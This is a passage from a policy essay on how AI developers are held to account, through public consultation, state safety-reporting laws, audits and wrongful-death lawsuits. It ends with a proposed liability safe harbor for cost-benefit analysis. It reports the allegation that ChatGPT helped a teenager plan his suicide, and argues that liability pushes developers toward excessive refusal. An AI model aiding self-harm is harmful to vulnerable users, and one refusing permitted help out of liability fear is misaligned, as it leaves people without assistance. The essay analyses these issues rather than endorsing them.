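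Developers also decide what to do with the results. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability from this exercise to Claude's rules. In January 2026 it replaced its list with a much longer constitution of its own. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. Such exercises can show where a company's values differ from the public's, but they don't give the public power to overrule the company.

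### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

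These laws give outsiders information that a developer might otherwise keep private, but they focus on disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a change to a chatbot's self-harm rule led to 135 more suicides a year, each would be a separate event, and the framework would not have to cover them.

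A separate California law on companion chatbots comes closer. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports would show how often the safeguard is used, but not how many people it saves.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework could approve a rule that does more harm than the alternative, so auditors would also need to see the company's estimates of harm.

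### Lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in 2025, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that year, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

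Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, but they can compensate families only if the company has money. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

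Lawsuits also push developers toward refusing, because someone harmed by a refusal will find it hard to prove that the refusal caused the harm. Viscusi proposes a safe harbor for companies that analyze risks as government agencies do. If a safety measure failed a proper cost-benefit test, the company would not be negligent for leaving it out, and an injured person's lawyers couldn't show the analysis to the jury. If the measure passed and the company still rejected it, the analysis would not be protected.

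This would remove some of the incentive to stay ignorant, but a company could choose assumptions under which every expensive safeguard failed a cost-benefit test. Ford's memo reached its result using a dollar value per life that now looks far too low, and that value came from the regulator. A better version would protect an analysis only if the developer had filed it with a regulator beforehand and opened its data to independent checking. Juries should still see the analysis, along with an explanation of the harm the alternative would have caused.
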